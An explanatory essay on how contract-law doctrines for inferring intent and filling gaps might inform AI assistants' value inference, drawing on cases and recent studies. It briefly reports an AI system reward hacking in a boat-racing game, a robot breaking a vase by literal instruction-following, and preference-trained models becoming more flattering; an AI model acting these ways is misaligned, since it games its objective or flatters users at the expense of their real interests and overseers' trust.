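# Legal doctrines for working out what a person wanted, and their use by AI assistants

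## Inferring what someone wants, and why look to law

Courts, guardians, executors and employees have long had to infer from incomplete evidence what another person wanted. A judge decides what two companies meant by a clause they now dispute. An executor carries out the will of someone who can no longer explain it, and a daughter tells a hospital what her unconscious father would have chosen. American and English law has developed doctrines for these tasks. Each doctrine is a settled body of rules and reasons that courts apply to one kind of case. AI assistants now book, buy and write on people's behalf, which raises a similar problem, and some legal scholars and computer scientists think these doctrines could help.

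*Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a traveller who tells ChatGPT to book a room at "the best hotel in Speedway, Indiana" for 30 May 2027. Speedway hosts the Indianapolis 500 motor race that day, and the highest-rated hotel with a vacancy charges $1,000 a room. An equally well-rated hotel in neighbouring Indianapolis would cost far less.

The request sets no price limit. "Best" could mean the highest rating or the best room for a sensible price, and "in Speedway" could be the whole point of the trip or a loose name for the area. If the traveller has a ticket for the race, a room near the track may well be worth $1,000. A traveller with some other purpose may not know that the race is on and might, as Boeglin suggests, gladly pay to be away from the crowds. All of these travellers could have typed the same request. ChatGPT currently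 asks before it takes any consequential action, which Boeglin considers wise for now. But the user will not always be there to answer, and an assistant that has to check every such decision is of limited use.

In law, a principal is a person for whom someone else acts, and an agent is the human or firm that acts for them. Computer scientists also use "agent" for software. This can cause confusion because American agency law does not currently recognise an AI system as an agent, so "assistant" is the safer word for the software.

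Computer scientists call this task value inference. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) defines it as "the process of identifying values and reasoning about how humans prioritize values". The paper divides it into finding out which values matter in a given setting, estimating how each person ranks them, and combining many people's rankings into one. An assistant with a single principal can usually skip the last step. In Speedway the values might be comfort, thrift and nearness to the track, and the assistant needs to estimate how this traveller ranks them on this occasion. Rankings can change with the situation. Liscio and colleagues point out that someone who generally puts freedom above safety may reverse the order in a pandemic. For an assistant, value inference also has to cover the principal's goals, such as seeing a race.

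### The evidence an assistant has

The obvious way to learn what someone wants is to look at their instructions, but people leave a great deal out of them. Boeglin retells a thought experiment that AI researchers published in 2016, in which a robot is ordered to carry a box across an office as fast as possible and a valuable vase stands in the way. A human worker would go round the vase without being told, but the robot knocks it over because its orders don't mention vases. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives a more everyday example, in which a traveller asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover.

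Ellis and Huang also compared written instructions with the main alternative, a record of past choices. Their 267 American participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an AI that would later choose for them, and then made 13 new choices themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 71% of the new choices when given only a participant's instructions and 74% when given only the earlier choices. Two past choices were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions. When an AI wrote the instructions instead, they worked about as well as the past choices, which suggests that written instructions can carry the information but people have trouble describing their own preferences.

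Past choices were the better guide by only three percentage points, and the conditions favoured them because the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones. A traveller's booking history may contain nothing like a $1,000 room on race day. Machine-learning researchers use the term distributional shift for this problem, in which a system learns from one range of situations and then meets a different one. Results also varied between participants. Choices were the better guide for about half of them, instructions for a quarter, and the two tied for the rest. When asked which kind of information the AI should use on their behalf, participants did about as well as chance at picking the better one.

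A past choice also doesn't show why someone made it. Someone who has always booked cheap rooms may be thrifty, or may have had an employer with a strict travel budget. Liscio and colleagues therefore want systems to learn from the justifications people give as well as from what they do. People would also rather not repeat some of their choices. Boeglin points to studies of social media and targeted advertising, where algorithms use past behaviour to predict what will hold a user's attention. According to some of those studies, people with alcoholism or a gambling addiction are more likely to see content about alcohol or gambling.

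Feedback in training is a less visible kind of evidence. Before releasing an assistant, a developer typically has people compare or rate its responses, then adjusts the model to produce more of what they rated highly. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that this method assumes preferences adequately represent values. The ratings themselves also give some reason for doubt. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,396 people who first said how much seven qualities, including factual accuracy and safety, mattered to them in an AI's responses, and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. Features they had not been asked about, such as length and formatting, tracked the ratings at least as closely as text measures designed to capture the seven qualities.

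These people may still have known their own minds. Participants who gave a quality high priority favoured responses from models that other participants perceived as strong on it. This link did not hold when Chen and colleagues measured the quality by features of the text. Specific requests were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers, even in an earlier conversation, gave length less weight in their ratings. If that carries over to travel, a complaint that the last hotel was too far from the station may be better evidence of what someone wants than a profile that lists "comfort" as a priority. However, the study covers ratings of chatbot answers from 2023, and nobody in it was spending money.

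Two years later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) returned to 530 of the same people for *PRISM-X* and had them talk to models trained on their ratings and to models without that training, without telling them which was which. The participants preferred the trained models, which were also wordier, more flattering and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. People reward these traits in a short conversation but might not want them in an assistant they use for a year. Feedback of this kind records what raters liked when they gave the rating, and most of the raters are not the principal.

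That leaves knowledge of what people in general want, which is hard to improve on. Kirk and colleagues found that training on an individual's own ratings was only marginally better than training on everyone's ratings pooled together. Chen and colleagues got a similar result when predicting choices they had held back from the analysis. Personal information improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the whole group improved it by 1.11 points. This may be partly because there was little data on each person, since the typical participant had held only six conversations.

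*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that people can predict what near-strangers would want, even about outcomes the stranger has never considered, because many values serve other values. Someone who wants a flu vaccination wants it in order to avoid flu, so an observer who knows they want to avoid flu can often infer that they want the vaccination. An assistant can use this sort of general knowledge to infer that most travellers would balk at $1,000 for one night. But the same knowledge would mislead an assistant whose principal has been planning to see this race for years.

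### The proposal to learn from law

Courts work with much the same kinds of evidence, with the same defects, so several writers have suggested looking at how they handle it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield had already compared instructing an AI system to writing a contract, since no contract covers everything that may happen. John Nay, then a fellow at Stanford's centre for legal informatics, turned the parallel into a research programme in an article first posted in 2022. Because developers cannot list in advance the right action for every situation, *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) proposes that they use law both as a set of methods for conveying and interpreting directives and as a store of information about what a society values. Nay applies this point to assistants in *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information*, arguing that no complete "contract" between a person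 and an AI system is possible, so the system needs standards and background knowledge from outside the instruction.

Boeglin treats the task as part of the "alignment problem", the challenge of getting AI systems to identify human objectives and pursue them in ways that fit human values. He divides the problem into four parts.

- Control is about making the system take on human objectives and values while leaving it enough freedom to act on them. In the hotel example, it should not book anything without authority.
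- Orientation settles whose objectives and values count. The assistant should not choose a worse room because it earns the developer a higher commission.
- Divination is his name for uncovering those objectives and values from a person's words and actions, and it is the part that corresponds to value inference.
- Ethics limits what the system may do even for a willing principal, such as blackmailing the hotelier for a discount.

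Boeglin concedes that the four parts overlap. If a passenger tells a self-driving car to be "assertive" and it hits a pedestrian, people could reasonably disagree about which part went wrong.

A group of lawyers and computer scientists that included Boeglin later published a wider survey, *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026). It describes three pathways from law to AI design. The first takes the content of legal rules as a target, so that an assistant selling a product would refrain from fraud as a human seller must. The second uses methods of legal interpretation to guide how AI systems reason in situations that their rules do not clearly cover. The third uses legal concepts and institutions as a blueprint, such as the way agency law limits an agent's authority and sometimes obliges the agent to ask for clarification. Value inference does not fit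 neatly into any one pathway. The survey mostly discusses interpretation as a way for an AI system to read laws and its developer's written principles, while much of what it offers on reading a principal's wishes comes under the blueprint pathway.

Borrowing law's methods of inference is different from making AI obey the law. Nay calls the enforcement of law on AI systems and the people behind them "Law Governs Code," and the use of law as a source of knowledge "Law Informs Code." Boeglin compares law in the first role to an umpire and in the second to a coach. An assistant could comply with every statute in Indiana and still book the wrong room, because no law forbids paying $1,000 for a bed. It could also understand exactly what its principal wants and help with a fraud. Kolt and colleagues separate both projects from the regulation of AI companies, which places duties on the firms that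 build and use the systems. The proposal's supporters and critics disagree about whether methods designed for courts suit an assistant at all.

### Five questions to ask of any doctrine

Legal doctrines for finding out what someone wanted differ a good deal, and five questions bring out the differences.

1. Whose understanding counts? A subjective standard asks what this particular person meant. An objective standard asks what a reasonable observer would take the person to mean, judging by his or her manifestations, the legal term for words or conduct that show what someone wants. A traveller who privately uses "best" to mean "cheapest" might win under the first standard and would probably lose under the second.
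2. At what time? The traveller may have wanted one thing when typing the request, another on learning the price, and something else again on arriving in Speedway. A doctrine has to pick a moment.
3. On what evidence? Some doctrines keep the decision-maker close to the document. Others admit extrinsic evidence, meaning evidence from outside it, such as letters, habits or circumstances. A race ticket in the traveller's email would be extrinsic evidence about the booking.
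4. With what default? Every instruction leaves gaps, situations that arise and that it does not address. A default rule fills a gap unless the people concerned have said otherwise. The Uniform Commercial Code, which every American state has adopted at least in part, supplies many such rules for commercial dealings.
5. How sure must one be? The law's answer is a standard of proof, which sets how strong the evidence must be before a court may act on a conclusion.

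American courts commonly use three standards of proof. The lowest, preponderance of the evidence, requires that a claim be more likely true than not. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court called it the usual standard in civil litigation and applied it to employers who argue that a worker is exempt from overtime pay rules. Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard, which civil courts require only where a statute or the Constitution calls for it or in certain other rare cases. The highest, proof beyond a reasonable doubt, is required for a criminal conviction.

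Legal standards of proof rise with the harm a mistaken finding would do. An assistant's mistakes also vary in harm, since wrongly booking a room the traveller can cancel for free does less damage than wrongly booking a nonrefundable one. If the evidence suggests a 60% chance that the traveller is going to the race, it would meet the ordinary civil standard but not the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence.

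## How courts read the words of a contract

A court deciding what a contract term means first considers what the people who agreed to it meant, and later turns to general usage. American courts often follow the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of contract law published by the American Law Institute, which is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Restatement is not a statute, and states can depart from it. Open Casebook's *Interpretation*, a chapter of an online textbook, reprints the main sections with their official comments.

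### Whose meaning prevails

Under section 201, if both parties understood a term in the same way, the court gives it that meaning, even if it seems odd to an outsider. In one of the official illustrations, a contractor charges by the square yard of "concrete surface included in the bridge deck". Estimates exchanged by the parties counted only the top of the deck. If the court finds that both sides understood the phrase that way, the contractor cannot charge for the sides or the underside.

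If the parties understood the term differently, the court compares what each knew or had reason to know about the other's meaning when they made the agreement. In effect, the loss falls on whoever was better placed to notice the misunderstanding. When a buyer and a seller meant different things, for example, the buyer's meaning prevails if the seller knew it and the buyer did not know that the seller meant something else. It also prevails if the seller had reason to know it and the buyer had no reason to know the seller's.

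If neither party was better placed, neither has to accept the other's meaning, and there may be no contract. The classic example is *Raffles v Wichelhaus*, an English case of 1864. Raffles agreed to sell Wichelhaus 125 bales of cotton, to arrive on the ship *Peerless* from Bombay. Two ships of that name left Bombay, one in October and one in December, and nothing in the contract's wording pointed to one rather than the other. The buyer said he had meant the October ship and refused the cotton that the seller delivered from the December one. The court ruled for the buyer without giving reasons, and lawyers have since explained the result by saying that the parties had no shared meaning.

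*Joyner v. Adams*, which a North Carolina appeals court decided in 1987, is an example of a judge skipping the comparison. Marguerite Joyner leased land to a developer, J. R. Adams, at a fixed rent. If he had not developed all of it by 30 September 1980, he would owe years of rent increases retroactively. On that date one lot had roads, water and sewer lines but no building. Joyner took "developed" to mean that construction was at least ready to begin on every planned building, while Adams took it to mean that the lots were ready to build on, which was how the local property market used the word.

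The trial judge found that Joyner and Adams had meant different things but awarded Joyner $93,695.75 because Adams had drafted the clause. The appeals court sent the case back. The judge first had to decide whether Adams knew or should have known what Joyner meant, and whether Joyner knew or should have known what Adams meant. Joyner would lose unless that comparison favoured her.

### Which evidence counts for more

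To work out what the parties meant, a judge following section 202 considers all the circumstances, gives great weight to the parties' main purpose if it is clear, and reads the document as a whole. Ordinary words get their ordinary meaning and technical words their technical one, unless the parties showed a different intention. When the evidence conflicts, section 203 ranks it, from strongest to weakest:

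1. the express terms of the contract
2. course of performance, meaning how the parties have acted under this contract
3. course of dealing, meaning how they acted under earlier contracts with each other
4. usage of trade, meaning what people in that business usually do or mean

A court applies the ranking only if it cannot read all four as consistent. Suppose a contract for horsemeat scraps requires "minimum 50% protein", and both parties know that the trade treats 49.5% as 50%. A delivery at 49.5% complies. The trade usage shows what the parties meant by "50%", so it does not override the express term.

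How the parties act under a contract can be very strong evidence of its meaning, since they know best what they meant. In another illustration, a company pays royalties for a secret antiseptic formula, keeps paying for 25 years after medical journals publish it, and then argues that its duty to pay ended on publication. Those payments count heavily against it. However, courts give this special weight only to repeated conduct that the other side knew about and could have objected to, so a single cheap booking would not qualify as evidence of what a traveller means by "best hotel".

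Courts also prefer a reading that makes every term reasonable and effective. One licence in the Restatement sets a royalty of 50 cents per 1,000 feet of pipe for output up to 5 million feet a year, and 30 cents per 1,000 feet "for an output of over 5,000,000 feet". On a literal reading, a manufacturer would owe $2,000 on 4 million feet but only $1,800 on 6 million. A court would therefore apply the lower rate only to the excess, which makes the royalty on 6 million feet $2,800. Courts also give more weight to specific terms than to general ones, and more to negotiated terms than to standard wording.

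In *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. International Sales Corp.* (1960), a federal court in New York used nearly all these kinds of evidence to interpret the word "chicken". A Swiss company had ordered frozen chickens in two sizes, and the New York seller shipped stewing birds, which are older and tougher, for the larger size. The buyer argued that "chicken" meant a young bird fit for broiling or frying. Judge Henry Friendly found that the word alone could mean either kind of bird.

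The contract called for government-inspected birds, and the Department of Agriculture's regulations counted stewing birds as chickens. Witnesses from the trade disagreed with one another. The seller was new to the poultry business, so a special trade meaning would bind it only if it knew of that meaning or the usage was too widespread to miss. The price also counted against the buyer's reading, because young birds of the larger size cost more on the market than the seller was charging. Friendly ruled for the seller because the buyer had not met its burden of proving the narrower meaning, so he did not have to decide what "chicken" means in general.

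If doubt remains after all this, a court may read the term against the party who wrote it. Section 206, which Trans-Lex reproduces, applies this preference only among reasonable meanings. The *Joyner* court explained that the preference rests on the policy that drafters can protect themselves, are more likely to know where the wording is uncertain, and may have left it obscure on purpose. It has little to do with finding out what anyone wanted. The court refused to use it against Adams because both sides were experienced and had negotiated the clause closely.

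### A clear clause with an alarming result

English courts apply the objective standard more strictly. In *Arnold v Britton* (2015), the UK Supreme Court disregarded evidence of what either side privately intended and asked how a reasonable person with the parties' background knowledge would have read the words.

The case concerned a leisure park of 91 chalets on 99-year leases. Each lease required the tenant to pay "a proportionate part of the expenses" of maintaining the park, then gave a figure of £90 a year. In most leases the figure rose by 10% every three years, but in the 25 disputed leases it rose by 10% every year. Under a disputed lease granted in 1980, the charge would be about £2,529 in 2015 (£90 × 1.1³⁵) and about £579,000 in 2072 (£90 × 1.1⁹²). With a rise every three years instead, it would be about £257 in 2015 and £1,570 in 2072.

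The court enforced the yearly increase by four votes to one. Lord Neuberger, for the majority, read the opening words as the purpose of the charge and the rest as the way to calculate it. He judged commercial common sense as of the date of the contract. Annual inflation had exceeded 10% for several years during the 1970s and 1980s, so a fixed rise could have looked like an acceptable gamble to both sides. He also held that a court should not rescue people from an unwise bargain. The UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* reports his view that judges could not rewrite a clause just because events had not turned out as the parties expected.

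Lord Carnwath dissented. He thought the two halves of the clause were in tension, since a fixed sum need not be proportionate to anything. He would have treated the £90 and its increases as an upper limit on each tenant's share of the real costs. He considered the landlord's reading so commercially improbable that only the clearest words could justify it.

The majority's reasoning is hard to fault on what the words meant when the parties signed, but it is a weaker guide to what the tenants wanted. Someone who accepts rises of 10% a year while prices are rising faster probably wants protection from inflation, and the clause stopped providing that when inflation fell. Between 1998 and 2002, when inflation was around 3%, some tenants even agreed to switch from three-yearly to yearly rises. The majority found this extraordinary but enforced those leases as well.

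### Textualists and contextualists

Lawyers have argued for centuries about how far a judge should look beyond the written contract. Textualists want judges to rely on its plain meaning, while contextualists want them to also consider evidence of the negotiations and circumstances. *Contract Interpretation 2.0* (Cunningham, 2018) points out that scholars in the two camps even disagree about which approach some states follow, with each camp classifying the same states as its own.

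When parties adopt a document as the final and complete record of their deal, the parol evidence rule prevents either of them from relying on an earlier agreement to contradict it or add to it. In one Restatement illustration, a couple transfer their ranch to relatives and keep an option to buy it back. Everyone agrees orally that the ranch will stay in the family, but the deed does not address whether the couple may sell the option to an outsider. The oral agreement prevents that sale if the deed is only a partial record of the deal, but has no force if the deed is a complete record.

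Courts also disagree about when outside evidence can be used to show what the words in a document mean. Textualists generally admit it only after finding the text ambiguous. Contextualists reply that a judge may not notice an ambiguity without the evidence. For example, the ship name "*Peerless*" looks clear until the judge learns that two ships had that name. The Restatement follows the contextualist view on this point, since its rules on circumstances and purpose apply whether or not the text is ambiguous.

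Textualists argue largely from cost and certainty. A judge can often settle the meaning of a document without a trial, and businesses can plan around wording that a court will enforce. Textualism also makes it harder for a party to invent a favorable account of the agreement after the deal goes bad. Contextualists care more about avoiding error, because an inexpensive, predictable decision is of little use to people who meant something else.

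Which side is right may depend on the size of the contract. Suppose, with invented figures, that reading the document alone costs the parties $20,000 and gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, while a full trial costs $100,000 and is wrong 10% of the time. If a wrong answer costs $500,000, the average total cost is $120,000 for the document alone and $150,000 for the trial. If a wrong answer costs $2 million, the totals are $420,000 and $300,000, so the trial is cheaper. The real error rates are unknown because there is usually no independent record of what the parties meant.

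Textualism can take courts considerable work. *Generative Interpretation* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2023) describes the litigation over whether insurance policies that excluded "flood" also excluded damage from the water that broke through New Orleans's levees during Hurricane Katrina. Policyholders argued that the word might not cover a disaster caused by human negligence. A federal appeals court consulted four dictionaries, an encyclopedia, two treatises and a mixture of earlier cases before holding that "flood" unambiguously covered any inundation. Critics accused the court of merely confirming a preference for business.

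In *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (2008), Lawrence Solan, Terri Rosenblatt and Daniel Osherson asked people whether contract terms covered various disputed events, and then how many others would give the same answer. People, including judges, tended to overestimate how many agreed with them. A judge who finds a term's meaning plain may therefore be relying on a personal reading that many competent speakers would reject. This gives judges reason to doubt that they can do without outside evidence, though the experiment doesn't show that such evidence would lead them to the right answer.

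### Do AI models read rules consistently?

AI developers face a version of this problem when they write rules in ordinary language. Anthropic, for example, has trained its Claude models partly by having a model judge responses against a list of principles that the company calls a constitution. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured how much AI judges disagree about such principles and tried two remedies from law.

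They adapted 56 rules from Claude's constitution and drew 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged whether the responses followed the rules. In a first pass over 1,000 scenarios, at least one model dissented in more than half the cases for 20 of the 56 rules. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the models disagreed in more than 85% of cases.

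He and colleagues measured disagreement with Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For one rule and one scenario, the formula is:

H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here y is a possible verdict, p(y) is the share of interpreters who reach it, and Σ adds the results for all verdicts. With two possible verdicts, H is 0 when the interpreters all agree and 1 when they split evenly. If four of five models classify a response as compliant, H = −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2), or about 0.72. A three-to-two split gives about 0.97.

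One remedy was to tell all five models to use the same method of interpretation. He and his colleagues wrote 12 such instructions. One called for a narrow reading, like textualism, and one for a broad reading that follows a rule's purpose. The other ten came from canons of construction, the traditional rules of thumb for reading statutes. The researchers tested the instructions on the five rules on which the models had disagreed most, using all 5,000 scenarios. Disagreement was at or near its highest without an instruction. Almost any method helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

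The other remedy was to rewrite the rules, as a legislature or agency might clarify a vague statute. This time a single Qwen model acted as all 12 interpreters, applying each method in turn. A smaller model proposed new wording for the five rules on which the interpreters disagreed most, and He and colleagues looked for versions that lowered the entropy without changing the meaning much. On the 5,000 test scenarios, average entropy ranged from 0.265 to 0.413 for the original rules and from 0.016 to 0.096 for the best revisions.

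But some of that agreement may have come from changing what the rules required. One original rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, but the revision only forbids promoting or condoning them. A soup recipe clearly satisfies the revision but arguably fails the original. Most of the seven people who compared the chosen revisions with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues acknowledge that consistency does not guarantee a match with what the rule's author intended.

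Interpreters can all agree and still be wrong. Five judges could all conclude that "*Peerless*" meant the October ship when the seller meant the December one. AI judges may also agree because they resemble one another. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco asked 26 models and 500 people 25 questions about what is legally reasonable, and found that the models' answers were more uniform than the people's.

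### How stable are the models' readings?

Some lawyers hope AI can help courts read contracts. Arbel and Hoffman proposed giving a language model the contract and some outside evidence to predict what the parties would have said they meant. Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court in Atlanta asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a dispute over whether an insurance policy's use of the word covered installing a trampoline. He found its answer closer to his own intuition than the dictionaries' definitions were. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) objects that asking such a question assumes there is one correct answer.

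A model's answer can also depend on the wording of the question. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the law professor Jonathan Choi generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five scenarios from Arbel and Hoffman. The models' judgments varied considerably with the wording, the model used and the method of extracting an answer. Brandon Waldon and co-authors also showed that small edits to a prompt could steer a model's reading. A party could therefore keep rephrasing the question until the model gave a favorable answer.

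Purushothama and colleagues then ran a larger test with 15 models and 138 insurance disputes, phrasing each question in nine ways. Some phrasings reversed the order of the options, and others added a negative. Out of 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, only nine produced the same judgment under all nine phrasings. That figure overstates the models' inconsistency, because one phrasing required them to say whether they disagreed that someone was *not* covered, which is hard for people too. Even without the four most troublesome phrasings, the judgments all matched in only a third of the combinations.

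The researchers also compared the models with more than 1,300 people who had judged the same disputes. GPT-4 came closest. With the best prompt phrasing, it could predict the majority view 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". In one dispute, a sculptor fills her bath with paint, the bath cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people did.

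There is less evidence on how models compare with real courts. In *Beyond Words*, Scher (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo text from eight federal appeals cases and asked whether the text was ambiguous. The model disagreed with the court in four. Eight cases are too few to support a firm conclusion, and a court's finding of ambiguity is itself open to dispute.

These models are now several generations old, and newer ones do better on some related tasks. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment in which 61 federal judges had decided which state's law applied to a car accident. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law in every case, while the judges had followed it 52% of the time. However, the experiment was designed to have a legally correct answer, and it tested the choice between two states' laws rather than the interpretation of a disputed word.

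Evidence on rephrasing is also mixed outside law. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten pairs of reworded moral dilemmas, and each model gave matching verdicts on at least nine. With only ten pairs, the true rate of matching verdicts could be noticeably lower. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger study, with 13 models and four sets of factual and mathematical questions. Rewording the questions barely changed overall accuracy, but the share of individual answers that switched between right and wrong reached more than 23%.

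None of these tests can show whether a model has found what two contracting parties actually meant, because that requires contracts whose intended meaning researchers know independently. Arbel and Hoffman (2026) came close to this in *Generative Gap Filling* by hiding clauses that the parties had agreed to and asking models to predict them.

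## How courts fill in what a contract leaves out

A contract may have no words on the point in dispute, which leaves a court nothing to interpret. For example, a music hall may burn down before a concert, or the price list used in a supply agreement may go out of print, and the contract may not cover it. Courts sometimes refuse to help, but they often add a term. They usually say they aim to give the parties the deal they would have made if they had thought about the problem, which lawyers call the hypothetical bargain. But a judge with no text to follow may add his or her own preferences and attribute them to the parties.

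### Tests for an unwritten term

English courts have two well-known tests for implying a term. The business-efficacy test goes back to *The Moorcock* (1889). A shipowner arranged to unload at a wharf on the Thames, and the ship was damaged when it settled on hard ground at low tide. Nobody had promised that the riverbed was safe, but the Court of Appeal held that the wharf's owners had undertaken to take reasonable care over it, because the arrangement would have been unworkable otherwise.

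The officious bystander test comes from *Shirlaw v Southern Foundries* (1939). The judge imagines a busybody interrupting the negotiations to suggest the missing term. If both parties would have testily answered "Oh, of course!", the term was already part of the deal. A court cannot use either test to add a term just because it would be fair.

The best-known American case is *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon*, which New York's highest court decided in 1917. Lady Duff-Gordon, a fashion designer, gave Otis Wood the exclusive right to market her name and designs in return for a share of the profits. When he sued her for endorsing products without his knowledge, she argued that there was no contract because he had never promised to do anything. Judge Benjamin Cardozo found an implied promise to make reasonable efforts, describing the writing as "instinct with an obligation, imperfectly expressed".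 He reasoned that Wood's rights were exclusive, so she would earn nothing from them unless Wood worked.

Arbel and Hoffman treat the opinion as an inference from the rest of the contract, aided by common sense. That inference may have been wrong. The legal scholar Victor Goldberg pointed out that Wood's earlier licence to market Kewpie dolls contained an express promise of best efforts. Wood evidently knew how to write such a promise, so its absence from the later contract could have been deliberate.

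Section 204 of the Restatement covers missing terms more generally. If a bargain is definite enough to be a contract but the parties have not agreed on an essential term, the court supplies one that is "reasonable in the circumstances". Speidel's *Restatement Second* (1982) gives the example of someone who starts work for a price "to be agreed", and the customer then backs out. Under older contract law there was no contract, even if the worker could prove the market price. A court following section 204 first decides whether the two sides meant to commit themselves without a price, and if they did, it supplies a reasonable one.

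Commentators disagree about what makes a term reasonable. Speidel reads the official comments to mean that a court should apply community standards of fairness and policy, not guess what the parties would have agreed to. On Arbel and Hoffman's reading of the same comments, a court should start with the document's meaning and the probability that the parties would have used a particular term, and turn to community standards only where there was in fact no agreement. The difference matters if section 204 is to serve as a model for working out what people want, because a term can meet community standards even if neither party would have chosen it.

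Speidel also complains that section 204 sends courts into the commercial context "without a paddle". The section doesn't settle who has to prove what, or how a judge should find out the community's standards. The principles of international commercial law that Trans-Lex publishes set out a clearer order. The parties' intention comes first. If a tribunal cannot establish that with enough certainty, it considers the nature and purpose of the contract, then good faith, and finally reasonableness.

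### Default rules for typical and unusual people

Working out a hypothetical bargain for every gap would be expensive, so the law has default rules. Many are majoritarian defaults, which set the terms most people in the situation would want, much as intestacy rules do for people who die without a will. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, for example, if a buyer and seller mean to be bound but leave the price open, the price is a reasonable one at the time of delivery. Most traders would accept that, and those who wouldn't can agree on a different term.

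In 1989, Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner drew attention to penalty defaults, which work in the opposite way. These are terms that at least one party would dislike, meant to make that party speak up. Their best-known example is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case of 1854. A carrier was late in delivering a mill's broken crankshaft, and the mill stood idle while it waited. The court refused to award the mill's lost profits because the carrier had not known that the delay would stop the mill. Customers with an unusual amount at stake therefore have a reason to say so, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

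Majoritarian defaults estimate what people want, though they can be wrong about any particular person. *Hadley* is not evidence that mill owners are content to bear the cost of a late delivery, because a penalty default is not an estimate of what people want. Both kinds of rule rely on people with unusual wishes to mention them, which is reasonable only if those people know the rule exists.

Some gaps have no typical answer. Ben-Shahar (2009), in *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules*, points out that a term such as the price only divides the gains from a deal, so no single figure is best for both sides together. The term they would have agreed on depends on which side was in the stronger position. Ben-Shahar therefore explores filling such gaps in favour of the stronger party. This may well match what the parties would have agreed, but the result need not be fair.

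### Three reasons for silence

The right response to a gap in a contract depends partly on why the gap exists. Arbel and Hoffman distinguish three reasons for gaps, building on the contracts scholar Allan Farnsworth's work in the 1960s.

Parties sometimes leave a term vague because they cannot agree on anything more exact, as when companies negotiating a merger settle for a promise of "reasonable efforts". They then have no common intention for a court to find, and a judge who fills the gap gives one side something it did not win in the negotiation. Arbel and Hoffman think that if a court acts at all, it should give little weight to what the parties would have wanted. They cite, for example, a proposal to complete deliberately incomplete contracts on terms that favour the defendant.

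In other cases the parties agreed on a term but didn't write it down. They may have thought the problem too unlikely to be worth a lawyer's time, or known that the default rule suited them. A court that supplies the term is then doing what they expected, and it must find out what they actually understood.

The remaining possibility is that nobody thought of the problem. Few people who shipped goods through the Suez Canal before 2021 had planned for a container ship getting stuck across it. The parties had no intention about what should happen, but the rest of the contract may show which risks each was willing to take and what they cared about most. The hypothetical bargain fits this situation best, although it can only estimate an agreement the parties never made.

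These reasons are hard for an outsider to tell apart. Failing to think about a risk can itself be a decision not to spend money on it, and a negotiator may keep quiet about a contingency for fear of looking litigious. Katz (2005), in *Contractual Incompleteness*, observes that parties routinely don't focus on a gap until they are arguing about it. By then, each has a motive to remember an understanding that helps their own case.

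An instruction from one person to an assistant involves no opposing party. The closest equivalent to a disagreement is a principal who is undecided. A traveller torn between seeing the race and saving $800 has no settled preference for an assistant to discover, however much it knows about the traveller.

### An AI objective as an incomplete contract

The comparison between contracts and AI objectives predates today's assistants. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) wrote about systems that learn from a reward function, a formula that scores every action in every situation. They argued that such a formula is bound to be incomplete, for much the same reasons that contracts are. Designers cannot foresee everything, and covering more situations takes time and money. They don't know how to measure or teach some of what they care about. They may also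 leave a matter open on purpose because they expect to know more later.

Their paper describes a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points. The system scored highly by circling the same targets and never finished the race. Adding more rewards does not always solve this sort of problem. Economists had already shown that paying teachers by their pupils' test scores can lead them to put less effort into things that tests don't measure, such as creative problem-solving. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that designers should sometimes not reward an easily measured goal if they cannot also reward the other goals that matter.

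Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield used the 2016 thought experiment about the vase to ask why a human worker is more careful than the robot. They answered that the worker's contract also has implied terms. The worker knows, without reading it anywhere, that someone who breaks the vase may have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed, while the robot has only its formula. They conjectured that any robust solution would have to let an AI system draw on a community's norms as the worker does.

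The system would have to predict which actions the people around it would condemn in the circumstances, and count that against those actions. A fixed list of norms would not be enough. If the box holds equipment that doctors urgently need, nobody will mind about the vase, unless perhaps the vase is sacred to the patients.

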